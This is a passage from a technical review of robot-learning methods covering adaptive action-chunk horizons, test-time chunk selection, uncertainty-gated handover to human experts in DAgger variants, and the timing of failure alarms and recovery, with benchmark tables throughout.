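| Fixed, 25 actions | 51.8% | 25.0 |
| Fixed, 50 actions | 49.8% | 50.0 |
| AAC | 47.1% | 26.8 |
| Flow-field score | 52.3% | 29.6 |

The flow-field method's lead over the better fixed horizon is again too small to distinguish from chance. AAC did clearly worse than the 25-action horizon despite having almost the same average horizon, so it probably replanned at the wrong moments. The door tasks support this explanation. The robot opened a double door in 36% of trials with AAC and 62% with the flow-field score, which led to fewer decisions. Ben-Ami and colleagues suggest that AAC replans unnecessarily when the samples have high entropy because several motions are valid.

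With objects in LIBERO tasks moved away from their usual positions, success was 47.2% with a fixed horizon of h = 10, 48.7% with AAC and 49.2% with the flow-field score. This comparison included no other fixed horizon. The adaptive methods also took much more computation, because they replanned more often and each decision took longer. Multiplying the average number of decisions by the time for each gives about 1.5 seconds per rollout for the fixed horizon, 5.7 for the flow-field score and 17.8 for AAC. A simulator can pause during these computations, but outside simulation objects may keep moving while the robot computes its next actions.

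*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the policy's cross-attention weights, which determine how strongly each action draws on each part of the input. It ends a chunk once the entropy of these weights is close to its maximum and no longer changing much. Unlike AAC's rule, this one depends on the level of the entropy. On held-out data, the error in the predicted actions rose sharply as the entropy approached its maximum, which is direct evidence that high entropy indicates unreliable actions.

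### Learning the horizon from success

*Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEHP, which chooses the execution horizon h without measuring uncertainty. DEHP adds a small network that takes the current state and the proposed chunk and outputs a probability for each possible h. Reinforcement learning trains this network on whether attempts succeed, while the policy that generates the chunks stays fixed.

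A second network estimates the value V of each state, which is the expected reward with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. After the robot executes h actions, the training program computes

$$\delta = R + \gamma^{h}\,V(\text{state after}) - V(\text{state before})$$

where R is any reward received during those actions. Suppose γ = 0.99, the state had a value of 0.6, and eight actions bring the robot to a state with a value of 0.7. Then δ = 0.99⁸ × 0.7 − 0.6, or about 0.05, which makes h = 8 more likely in similar situations. If the peg slips during those eight actions and the value falls to 0.4, δ is about −0.23, and h = 8 becomes less likely. The full method also takes later values of δ into account.

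| Simulated task | Best fixed horizon | DEHP |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching a table leg | 70.3% | 95.2% |
| Inserting three pegs | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Joining a needle and a syringe | 10.2% | 29.0% |

These gains are far larger than those from entropy. In the peg task, the network often set the horizon near 1 for the tightest hole and used longer horizons while the arm moved freely. Success on the tightest hole rose from 77.9% to 96.6%. When Zhao and colleagues added strong noise to the actions, DEHP raised overall success from 37.7% to 61.4%. That comparison is less fair, because the fixed baseline still used six actions per chunk, and two would have worked better with so much noise.

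The policies in these tests received object positions instead of images, and the network learned on the tasks used for testing. Training also requires many attempts with known outcomes, which are easy to collect in simulation but hard to collect on a real arm. The results show that a well-chosen variable horizon can help a lot in precise assembly, but not that uncertainty is a good way to choose it.

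### Where fixed horizons did as well or better

*Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) tested a small policy on LIBERO-Long. The policy includes a network that predicts the next internal state and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. The robot executes fewer actions when this uncertainty is high. Every setting used the same trained policy and the same 200 starting situations.

| Actions executed, out of 16 | Successes, out of 200 |
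|---|---|
| 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 52 |
| 8 | 67 |
| Adaptive | 61 |
| 15 | 80 |

The adaptive horizon did about as well as a fixed horizon of eight actions but worse than executing nearly the whole chunk. Success rose with every increase in the fixed horizon, so a rule that shortens the horizon had little chance of helping. Lee suggests that frequent replanning may switch between valid plans because each new chunk starts from fresh noise. Another possible explanation, which Lazzati and colleagues gave for the success of chunking, is that acting on older observations keeps the policy closer to its training data. The experiment did not test either explanation directly. It used one training run of a fairly weak policy, and Lee did not tune the adaptive setting for success.

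In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied moving objects, where one would expect new images to matter most. In one task, a real arm had to pick a red cube from a conveyor belt that was stationary or moving at 2.5 or 5 cm per second. They tried several values for AAC's minimum movement and used the best one. With π0.5, AAC still never beat the best fixed horizon, and it failed on the stationary belt and at 5 cm per second.

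Li and colleagues attribute AAC's failure partly to the delay from sampling 20 chunks. The time from sending an image to receiving the first action rose from 0.144 to 0.285 seconds, and a cube on the fast belt moves 0.7 cm in that added time. But delay can hardly be the whole explanation, because AAC also failed when the belt was stationary.

Their other explanation is that entropy is the wrong trigger for taking a new image. Entropy can be high because the scene is unfamiliar or because several actions are equally good, and a new image may not change the decision in either case. A confident policy can have low entropy even when the cube is about to move out of reach. A useful trigger would estimate whether a new image is likely to improve the next actions.

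The added delay depends heavily on the implementation, as the times for the policy alone and for AAC with 20 samples show.

| Study | Policy and GPU | Policy alone | With AAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | GR00T N1.5, A800 | 83 ms | 106 ms |
| Ben-Ami and colleagues | π0.5, A100 | 68 ms | 583 ms |
| Li and colleagues | π0.5, RTX 5090 | 144 ms | 285 ms |

The times Li and colleagues report include communication with the robot. Even so, estimates of the time AAC adds range from 23 to 515 milliseconds, so engineers need to measure it on their own system.

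### When a variable horizon helps

A variable horizon can help only if some stages of a task need frequent replanning and others benefit from longer motions, as in the peg task. In Lee's experiment, longer horizons worked better on average, and a fixed long horizon was enough.

Replanning also helps only if the new chunk is better than the rest of the old one. On the conveyor belt, Li and colleagues found that π0.5 fine-tuned for 1,000 steps worked best with h = 5, while π0.5 fine-tuned for 5,000 steps worked best with h = 15. The 5,000-step version barely moved at the start of each chunk. When it replanned early, the scene had barely changed, so it predicted another slow start and made little progress. An uncertainty score that doesn't account for this behavior can make the robot replan just before it would have started moving.

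How the robot executes its chunks may matter more than the rule for choosing h. In synchronous execution, the robot finishes its actions and then waits while the policy computes the next chunk, so shorter horizons cause more pauses. In asynchronous execution, the policy computes the next chunk while the robot moves. With h = 10, the synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of conveyor trials and the asynchronous methods in 60% to 75%. Smooth transitions between chunks also helped. A method that aligns each new chunk with the remaining actions of the old one did as well as a method that delivers its first action much sooner. These comparisons used only 15 to 20 trials per setting, so small differences are weak evidence.

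Testing several fixed horizons is therefore the sensible first step, since it requires no training and adds no computation to each decision. When a simulator can supply many attempts and reliable success labels, learning the horizon is the best-supported option. The case for using entropy is weaker, especially on real robots that must react quickly.

### Choosing among sampled chunks

A policy can also use extra samples to choose a better chunk. Bidirectional Decoding (Liu et al.) replans at every step but favors chunks consistent with its earlier plan. It samples N chunks from the policy and N from a weaker policy, then keeps the chunks in each group that are closest to the previously chosen one (backward coherence). From these, it selects a chunk that is also close to the stronger policy's remaining samples and far from the weaker policy's (forward contrast).

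If the previous chunk was moving toward the left side of a bowl and the new samples are split between left and right, backward coherence favors the left. The robot can then react to a small movement of the bowl without changing its grasp. Liu and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 32% (for example, from 50% to 66%). They tested the method on seven simulated benchmarks and two real tasks.

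However, if the robot has started toward the wrong object, backward coherence favors continuing toward it. Selecting chunks that agree may also hide a warning sign, because a monitor that compares only executed chunks would detect less inconsistency. Replanning at every step is hard for a large policy. A robot that executes 15 actions per second has 67 milliseconds per action, but the real VLA that Römer and colleagues used needed 170 milliseconds for a single chunk.

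Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, choose by confidence instead. Their method, MG-Select, works with VLAs that generate actions token by token and so provide a probability for every possible token. It usually samples four candidates. For each one, it compares the token probabilities P_i with the probabilities Q_i that the same policy gives when the instruction, the robot's state or both are hidden:

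$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{5} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_i \,\|\, P_i)$$

The method selects the candidate with the highest C, on the reasoning that a confident action should differ clearly from what the policy would do without this information. With π0-FAST, the sum covers only the first five tokens, which describe the broad shape of the motion. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy with some inputs randomly hidden, so that it produces meaningful probabilities when those inputs are missing.

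The table gives success on RoboCasa for a policy with this extra training.

| How the policy chooses | Candidates | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 1 | 42.7% |
| One random sample | 1 | 43.8% |
| Candidate with the highest probability | 4 | 46.8% |
| MG-Select | 4 | 48.1% |

Choosing the most probable of four samples, without the comparison to hidden inputs, gives most of the improvement. More candidates did not help consistently. Success was 46.1% with 16 candidates and 48.4% with 64. Jang and colleagues searched for the best settings on each benchmark and reported the best result, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

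On a real arm, success rose from 37.5% to 47.9%, but this comparison includes the benefit of the extra training. In a separate test with unfamiliar objects and no extra training, success rose from 53.1% to 71.9% (32 attempts per method). On another benchmark, choosing among four candidates increased the time per decision from 616 to 880 milliseconds. Using a separate model to judge the candidates achieved nearly the same success but took 1,195 milliseconds.

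Choosing among candidate actions by confidence can't help if all four reach for the wrong object. It seems better suited to tasks where the policy has the right goal but some of its samples are imprecise, such as grasping or releasing an object.

### Spending more solver steps where actions vary

*AdaFlow* (2024) uses uncertainty to set the amount of computation per sample in a flow policy. A separate network estimates the variance of the possible actions in the current state. The solver takes few steps from noise to action when this variance is low and more when it is high.

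This works because of the shape of the flow. At the start, the ideal velocity points from the noise x₀ to the average of all valid actions. One full step therefore lands exactly on this average:

$$x_0 + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[x_1] - x_0\bigr) = \mathbb{E}[x_1]$$

If the demonstrators always gripped a bowl at 2 cm, one step gives 2 cm, and nine more steps would not change the result. But if they gripped it at 2 or 8 cm equally often, one step gives 5 cm, a grasp that nobody demonstrated. Several smaller steps allow the path to bend toward one of the two demonstrated grasps.

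Aleatoric uncertainty causes false alarms in a monitor, but it is useful here because the solver needs more steps whenever several actions are possible, even if all of them are good and the policy is well trained on the task. The method can also reduce latency by using fewer steps when the action is clear. Its weak point is the variance estimate, which also comes from a trained network. In an unfamiliar scene, an estimate that is too low could make the solver stop after one step and output an average of incompatible actions.

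## Handing control to a person and choosing new demonstrations

A robot that raises an alarm can hand control to a person. The person's correction keeps the task from failing and can also be added to the training data, so an uncertainty score can help determine what a policy learns next.

### The takeover loop

DAgger has an expert label states that the policy itself has reached. In robot-gated versions, a monitor decides when the expert steps in:

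1. The policy controls the robot while the monitor computes a score.
2. When the score passes a threshold, the expert takes control, usually by steering the arm remotely.
3. The expert finishes the task or hands control back.
4. The correction joins the training set, and after a set number of corrections the program retrains the policy.
5. The program usually resets the threshold for the new policy.

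In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, a person watches the robot constantly and decides when to step in, which is impractical with many robots. EnsembleDAgger is robot-gated, meaning the robot decides when to hand over control, and it does so using the variance among several policies.

### Diff-DAgger

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use a single diffusion policy and its own training loss. During training, the program adds noise to a demonstrated action chunk, and the network f_θ learns to predict a target y, a fixed mixture of the noise and the clean chunk. For an observation o and a chunk a, the loss is

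$$\ell(o,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\bigl\|\,y-f_\theta(o,a^{(t)},t)\,\bigr\|^2$$

where a^(t) is the chunk after adding noise ε at level t. The method works as follows:

1. After training, the program computes this loss for every step of the demonstrations, averaging over a batch of 512 random draws. The threshold is the α-quantile of these losses, usually with α = 0.99.
2. At run time, the policy proposes a chunk. The program adds noise to this chunk and computes the same loss.
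3. If the loss exceeds the threshold K times in a row, the expert takes over and finishes the task. K was 1 or 2.
4. If the robot reaches the time limit without asking for help, the expert takes over anyway.

Requiring consecutive high losses prevents many false alarms. With 40 independent decisions and a 1% chance of a high loss at each, 33% of good rollouts contain at least one high loss, but only about 0.4% contain two in a row. In practice, losses at neighbouring steps are correlated, so the benefit is smaller.

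Varied demonstrations can make ensemble members appear to disagree, but they should not raise this loss much. If some demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a chunk that goes left is still recognizable with slight noise, and the network can remove the noise. However, the same network proposes the actions and evaluates them, so the loss may be low when the policy falls back on a familiar motion in a strange scene.

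Lee and colleagues tested the requests on 100 simulated rollouts per task, with image-based policies that succeeded about half the time. One of the baselines, ThriftyDAgger, uses an estimate of risk as well as ensemble variance.

| Task | Diff-DAgger TPR / TNR | EnsembleDAgger TPR / TNR | ThriftyDAgger TPR / TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.95 / 0.21 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, one expert | 0.83 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.02 |
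| Pushing a T-shaped block, two experts | 1.00 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.66 |
| Plugging in a charger | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

They report a 39% higher F1 score, but the published F1 and accuracy columns appear to be swapped, so the rates above are safer to use. They also used the same α and K for every method. A quantile that works well for the diffusion loss may work poorly for ensemble variance, which could partly explain the baselines' poor results.

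The two experts pushed the block in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues suggest that this raised the ensemble's variance on the training data, which raised the threshold, so the ensemble missed most failures.

The next table gives success without help after the last round of training. Every method had the same number of expert demonstrations.

| Task | Cloning alone | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
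|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 85% | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Pushing, one expert | 72% | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| Pushing, two experts | 71% | 59% | 68% | 79% |
| Plugging in a charger | 49% | 37% | 47% | 84% |
| Stacking cubes, real arm | 60% | not run | not run | 80% |
| Putting bread in a toaster, real arm | 80% | not run | not run | 95% |

Each real-arm result comes from 20 attempts, so the differences amount to four and three attempts. Some policies also learned to retry after a failed grasp, a behavior that ordinary demonstrations seldom show. On the pushing task, a round of retraining took 0.54 hours, while a round with an ensemble of five took 7.8 times as long.

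Diff-DAgger computes its score from the loss used to train a policy to remove noise. Flow policies have a similar loss, and later studies ran Diff-DAgger on one of them, π0.5. OpenVLA has no such loss because it outputs discrete tokens.

### Risk and a budget for interruptions

A familiar state can still need help. Threading a ring over a peg leaves little room for error, however many demonstrations show it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combine novelty, measured by ensemble variance, with risk:

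$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a)=1-Q(s,a)$$

Q is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will reach the goal from state s after action a, with later success counting slightly less. The robot hands control to a person when either novelty or risk is high. It takes control back when risk is low and its proposed actions are close to the person's. The risk threshold for taking control back is stricter than the one for handing it over, which keeps control from switching back and forth.

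Engineers choose the percentage of steps at which each score should trigger a request for help, and the thresholds are computed from it. For a rate of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of that score in states the robot has visited. Either score can trigger a request, so the total can approach 2%. In a simulated task with a ring and a peg, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. A fixed rate doesn't adjust as the policy improves, as *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) points out. Even with an excellent policy, the robot would still request help in the highest-scoring 1% of states.

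The table gives the workload per successful episode during training and the robot's success without help after training. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger hand control to a person when they predict a large difference between the robot's action and the one the person would take.

| Method | Requests | Human actions | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
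| HG-DAgger (the person decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |

ThriftyDAgger made fewer requests, but each lasted much longer. If switching adds L steps to each request, the workload is 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.46L + 13.2 for LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's workload is lower only when switching takes more than about 52 steps, and an episode lasted at most 175. Its policy also learned from more human data, but this can't explain the whole gain, since the version without novelty had nearly as much and did far worse.

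Hoque and colleagues also measured workload directly by having ten people each help three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With HG-DAgger, the participants had to watch the robots all the time and could not play.

| Method | Requests | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
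| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | n/a |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Here ThriftyDAgger needed less human work by every measure, and the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next-best methods. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. On a real surgical robot that laid a cable around four pegs, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 of 15 for HG-DAgger. Both policies succeeded in every attempt when a person could help.

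### When teachers merely differ

*Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2020) argues that uncertainty is often the wrong reason to ask for help. Suppose one teacher always passes an obstacle on the left and another always passes it on the right. A learner that imitates both correctly gives each side a probability of one half, so its entropy stays at 0.69 nats however much it learns. If it asks for help whenever its entropy exceeds 0.5 nats, it will always ask at this obstacle, even though either side is fine.

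Epistemic uncertainty should avoid this because it falls as data accumulate. But in a grid-world test with two different teachers, the estimate rose during training when the program used few samples. It started to fall only when the program used about 50.

The proposed alternative, APIL, learns to predict progress. During training, it labels a state "continue" if the learner later reaches the goal or at least halves the remaining distance, and "query" otherwise. In the grid world, every path led to the goal, so the learner didn't need to ask any questions. Only APIL learned to ask none with every type of teacher.

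The effect was smaller in a harder task, following written directions through photographed buildings. Replacing a consistent teacher with one who chose randomly among good actions raised an entropy-based method's requests from 27.1% to 39.0% of steps, and APIL's from 27.8% to 29.6%. APIL also succeeded more often (34.6% against 29.8%). It needs the teacher to report the distance to the goal, which is easy in a building with a map but hard in a task like folding a towel.

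The objection is strong against total entropy with a fixed threshold, but weaker against VFD, which compares what two policies have learned, and against Diff-DAgger. In the pushing task with two experts, variety had the opposite effect and led to the ensemble triggering too few requests for help.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses task progress to decide when a robot should request help, without asking a teacher for distances. Robometer, a VLM, estimates progress from the video. The robot requests help if the estimates fall steadily over a short window or fail to rise over a longer one. This rule stays the same when the policy changes. In four tasks on a real arm with π0.5, average success rose from 49% to 64% after two rounds of corrections. It rose to 55% with Diff-DAgger and 53% with ThriftyDAgger, both of which often interrupted successful rollouts. These averages are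 from 20 rollouts per task.

### Timely alarms and useful corrections

A correct alarm can still produce poor training data if the expert takes over at the wrong time. Much of the recording will show steps the policy already performs well if the expert takes over too early, or how to undo a mistake if the expert takes over too late.

In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by fixing the moment of takeover in a simulated drawer task and keeping the number of expert actions constant. Success after retraining was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the takeover came at step 80. They also compared Diff-DAgger with complete offline demonstrations, again with equal numbers of expert actions. Diff-DAgger detected failures fairly well, but its corrections produced a worse policy than the offline demonstrations in 8 of 15 combinations of task and VLA.

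Their own method measures how far the features passed from the vision-language model to the action generator differ from those in the demonstrations. It adjusts the threshold after each takeover. If the expert first has to reverse the robot's motion, the threshold falls so that the next request comes earlier. If the policy would have acted as the expert did, the threshold rises. This method gave the highest success in 13 of the 15 combinations. A program with access to the simulator played the expert, so the results depend on an expert who can complete the task from any takeover state.

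*AutoIntervene* (2026) ends a person's correction and returns control to the policy once its proposed actions again have enough support in the data, so the person doesn't record steps the data already covers.

### SAVE

Engineers can also use uncertainty before the robot moves, to decide which demonstrations to collect. SAVE, which Römer and colleagues introduced together with VFD, repeats these steps:

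1. The program computes VFD for a pool of possible starting scenes in every task, and averages the scores within each task.
2. It draws a task k with probability proportional to U_k^τ, where U_k is the task's average score and τ controls how strongly uncertain tasks dominate.
3. It selects the most uncertain starting scene in that task and asks a person for a demonstration.
4. After five such requests, or ten on the real arm, it fine-tunes the policies on an even mix of old and new data. Push-T used 30% old data.

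For two tasks with average uncertainty scores of 2 and 1, τ = 0 gives each a 50% chance of being selected, and τ = 2.5 gives the more uncertain one an 85% chance. Always choosing the most uncertain scene could use all the new demonstrations on a few odd cases.

Across three tasks on a real robot arm, SAVE averaged 47% success after 150 demonstrations, counting partial credit for completed stages. The best competing method reached 39% with the same number of demonstrations. In simulation, SAVE beat random choice by 13 percentage points in Push-T, 8 with X-VLA and 10 with FastWAM.

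Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right tasks. Choosing tasks by uncertainty, instead of uniformly, raised SmolVLA's success by 11.1 points, and choosing starting scenes by uncertainty added only 3.4 points.

Keller and colleagues repeated the SmolVLA experiment with several scores.

| How the program chose | Success after 75 requests | New demonstrations among the 75 |
|---|---|---|
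| At random | 54.7% | 46 |
| VFD | 61.9% | 69 |
| GU (variance between two policies' chunks) | 64.4% | 63 |
| KV-CTX (kernel-variance head) | 65.7% | 75 |

The procedure allowed requests for demonstrations that the policy already had, and more than a third of the requests made by random choice were such repeats. Part of SAVE's advantage may therefore come simply from avoiding repeats. A kernel-variance score drops sharply once a demonstration is added to the data, so KV-CTX never selected the same one twice. With three training runs per method, the differences among the three uncertainty scores are too small to rank them.

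### Referral to a stronger policy

In October 2026, Keller and colleagues also tested whether they could use uncertainty to choose which attempts to hand over. A stronger policy trained on more tasks stood in for a human helper and succeeded in 78% to 81% of attempts. The weaker policy succeeded in 24% before the extra demonstrations and about half after ten rounds of them.

The program ranked starting situations by uncertainty and gave the most uncertain ones to the stronger policy. In the table, a score of 0 is no better than referring situations at random, and 1 is as good as choosing with hindsight. For the last column, the researchers changed the instructions or images, and the stronger policy had trained on those kinds of change.

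| Score | All tasks together | Within a task, standard starts | Within a task, altered starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV-DEC | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| KV-CTX | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| VFD | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.29 | 0.06 | not tested |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | 0 | not tested |

Across tasks, counting demonstrations again worked as well as any uncertainty score. The system could leave only 30% of attempts to the weaker policy with KV-DEC, and 21% with VFD, while staying within two percentage points of the stronger policy's success rate.

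Referring an attempt to a stronger policy helps only when that policy does better under the same conditions. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded in 50% of attempts and the weaker one in none. When something hid the target object, the stronger policy's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the weaker one's, so referring those attempts reduced success. Moving the camera hurt both policies about equally. An uncertainty score describes only the weaker policy, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

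The helper could also be a general-purpose model. *WISER-RL* (2026) hands control to a GPT model when sampled action chunks disagree, and adds the resulting steps to the training data.

### One score for choosing data and raising alarms

A score that is good for choosing new demonstrations may not be good for raising alarms. Choosing demonstrations requires ranking tasks and scenes before the robot moves, and a poor choice wastes one demonstration. An alarm has to pick out the bad moments within a single rollout, and false alarms interrupt a robot that was doing well. An alarm should also respond to failures that more demonstrations would not prevent, such as a worn gripper dropping a bowl.

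The number of demonstrations is the clearest example, because it stays the same throughout a rollout. Progress scores, by contrast, can't be used before the robot first moves, because there is no progress to compare.

SAVE provides some evidence for using VFD to choose new demonstrations, and Römer and colleagues' tests provide some for using it as an alarm. SAVE alone would provide little evidence of VFD's value as an alarm.

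*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) introduced a score for choosing which states an expert should label, based on the distance to nearby expert states. When Zhao and colleagues used it to detect failures of π0.5, it did better than Diff-DAgger on all 11 tasks. But they had chosen the unfamiliar scenes to require behavior the policy had not learned, so the unfamiliar rollouts were probably mostly the same ones that failed, which favors any novelty score.

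If nobody needs to rescue the robot, engineers can choose the data after the rollout, without live alarms. Firouzkouhi and colleagues let the policy finish and then ask an expert about selected states, which reduced queries by up to 96% in simulation. *VR-DAgger* (2026) uses only failed episodes, finds the three moments of highest dropout variance, and shows a person short clips to correct. Because the outcome is already known, the person doesn't have to review uncertain moments from successful rollouts.

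## Whether alarms come in time and pay for themselves

Studies of runtime monitors usually report detection time as a share of the rollout, which doesn't show whether anything could still have prevented the failure at that point. An alarm a third of the way through is early enough if the robot can let go of a bowl and grasp it again, but too late if the bowl is already tipping off the table.

Ma and colleagues marked by hand when each failure began. This helps only partly, because a failure can become unavoidable before anyone can see it. To find when it becomes unavoidable, researchers have to try a response at different points in the same rollout and see when it stops working.

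### The last moment to stop

Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, did this for a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. Only friction holds the object, so a sudden change of direction can throw it off. An emergency stop prevents the fall only if it comes early enough.

A binary search finds the last step at which an emergency stop still keeps the object on the tray. Suppose the object falls at step 80. The program replays the same motion with an emergency stop at step 40. If the object stays on the tray, the program tries step 60, and if the object falls that time, it tries step 50. The search ends at a step where stopping works but stopping one step later does not. On the real robot, people had to reset the scene and repeat the motion for every trial.

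The PREFAIL monitor learns from these labels and estimates risk from camera images, the object's motion relative to the tray, and the state of the arm. An alarm that comes too late to be useful counts as a false positive, even though the object does fall. By this standard, the monitor had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.985 in cross-validation on 254 real rollouts. Every version of FAIL-Detect in the comparison flagged all the rollouts, for a precision of about 0.5. However, FAIL-Detect learns only from successes, while PREFAIL trained on failures labeled with their exact times.

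PREFAIL's correct alarms came, on average, 93% of the way to the last moment when an alarm would still be useful. Shangguan and colleagues consider this lateness a strength because the robot gets more done before it has to stop. Timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), by contrast, is highest for the earliest alarm. But a late alarm leaves little time for computation delays.

The robot can also slow down as the estimated risk rises, instead of stopping. In one example, a robot carrying an object on a tray would have dropped it 0.86 seconds into a motion planned to take 1.2 seconds. With the risk estimate controlling its speed, the robot kept the object on the tray and finished in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

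### The last moment to repair

For a robot that handles objects, stopping is often less useful than changing the plan. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated mobile robot in a kitchen. The robot's policy predicts 50 actions at a time and executes ten per second, so it can act for five seconds without using a new image. A world model predicts what the cameras should record during that time if the actions work as intended. When the observations keep differing from these predictions, CheckVLA raises an alarm and the policy rewrites the remaining actions.

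Computing the new actions takes three steps, so an alarm at step t is timely only if

$$t_{\text{onset}} \le t \qquad\text{and}\qquad t + 3 < t_{\text{irrev}}$$

t_onset is when the deviation becomes observable, and t_irrev is the earliest time after which none of the tested repairs can restore success. Suppose an object slips at step 15, none of the tested repairs works after step 30, and new actions start three steps after an alarm. An alarm at step 20 is timely, with seven steps to spare. An alarm at step 28 is too late because the new actions would start at step 31.

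CheckVLA was tested on rollouts in which the robot or the objects were deliberately disturbed, with each detector's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. It raised a timely alarm in 77.9% of the rollouts that would have failed, typically with 13 steps to spare. Disagreement among the policy's action samples, measured at the start of each chunk, gave timely alarms in 64.8%, and a version of the world model that ignored the robot's actions did so in 48.6%.

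Most alarms that came in time still did not prevent failure. A single repair prevented failure in 16.9% of the rollouts that would have failed and caused it in 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. With repeated repairs, the policy succeeded in 47.6% of disturbed rollouts, compared with 28.6% without repairs. The time t_irrev only marks when the last of several repairs stops working, and each repair may have had a low chance of success well before that.

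Heavy disturbances were easier to detect than light ones but harder to recover from. The share of timely alarms rose from 71.2% for light disturbances to 82.0% for heavy ones, while success fell from 50.1% to 34.2%. Annotators examined 140 of the remaining failures and attributed 31% to missed or late alarms and 24% to situations that became physically unrecoverable before the new actions could start.

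### The recoverability horizon

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, a paper from October 2026, estimate the chance of success throughout a rollout instead of looking only for the last possible repair. Their method works as follows:

1. The policy runs normally in a simulator. At every new chunk, the program saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy.
2. The program later restores each saved state and runs the task from there several times. It starts with four of these branches and increases the number to 16 when the result is close to the criterion for recovery.
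3. In some branches, the policy simply continues. In others, the robot first runs a fixed recovery script. It freezes, lowers and opens the gripper if it was closed, then retracts and lets the policy resume.
4. Each branch has only the steps that were left in the original rollout.

The branches add a little random noise to the arm's motion because OpenVLA-OFT would otherwise repeat the same failure every time it continued from a saved state.

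Let Q(s_t, a) be the probability of success when the robot uses response a from the state s_t, and let A be the set of available responses. The recoverability horizon is the latest saved step at which at least one response reaches a required probability τ:

$$H = \max\Bigl\{\,t : \max_{a\in A} Q(s_t,a) \ge \tau \Bigr\}$$

The main results use τ = 0.5. Because four branches are a small sample, the program estimates Q cautiously, using the lower quartile of its plausible values. Two successes in four branches are therefore not enough to reach 0.5.

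The study covered 1,562 rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, of which 262 failed, and ran 128,340 branches. The task was always to put a bowl on a plate, in either the original LIBERO scenes or the changed scenes from LIBERO-Plus. In two settings, the study added noise to OpenVLA-OFT's actions to weaken it.

| Policy and setting | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
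| OpenVLA-OFT, changed scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, changed scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

When either response was allowed, 34 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures in changed scenes were recoverable at some point. The other 32 did not meet the criterion for being recoverable at any saved state, so a faster detector would have helped only if the robot also had a better response. With added noise, the script made recovery less likely, perhaps because it wasted time or released a good grip when the policy only needed to try again.

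For the 14 failures that the policy could have recovered from by continuing, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. After the horizon, the policy's own chance of recovery was below one half. The horizon typically came 7 steps after the first grasp attempt and 34 steps before the robot dropped the object, in runs where those events occurred. An alarm at the drop would therefore usually have come after the horizon.

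The horizon also depends on the time limit. In a side experiment with π0.5, giving each branch a new time limit equal to the length of a typical success moved the median horizon 30 steps later. The chance of recovery doesn't always decline steadily either. In 8 of 20 failures that the researchers sampled more heavily, the script's chance of success rose again after falling. Binary search, as in PREFAIL, could miss the last useful moment in such a rollout because it assumes that once a response stops working, it never works again.

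### Late alarms and random alarms

When the horizon was measured by letting the policy continue, every real monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. A random alarm would usually be late too, so this result alone does not show that the monitors are slow. If the horizon is at step 44 of 220, an alarm at a random step comes after it 80% of the time. Across OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, random alarms were late about 73% of the time.

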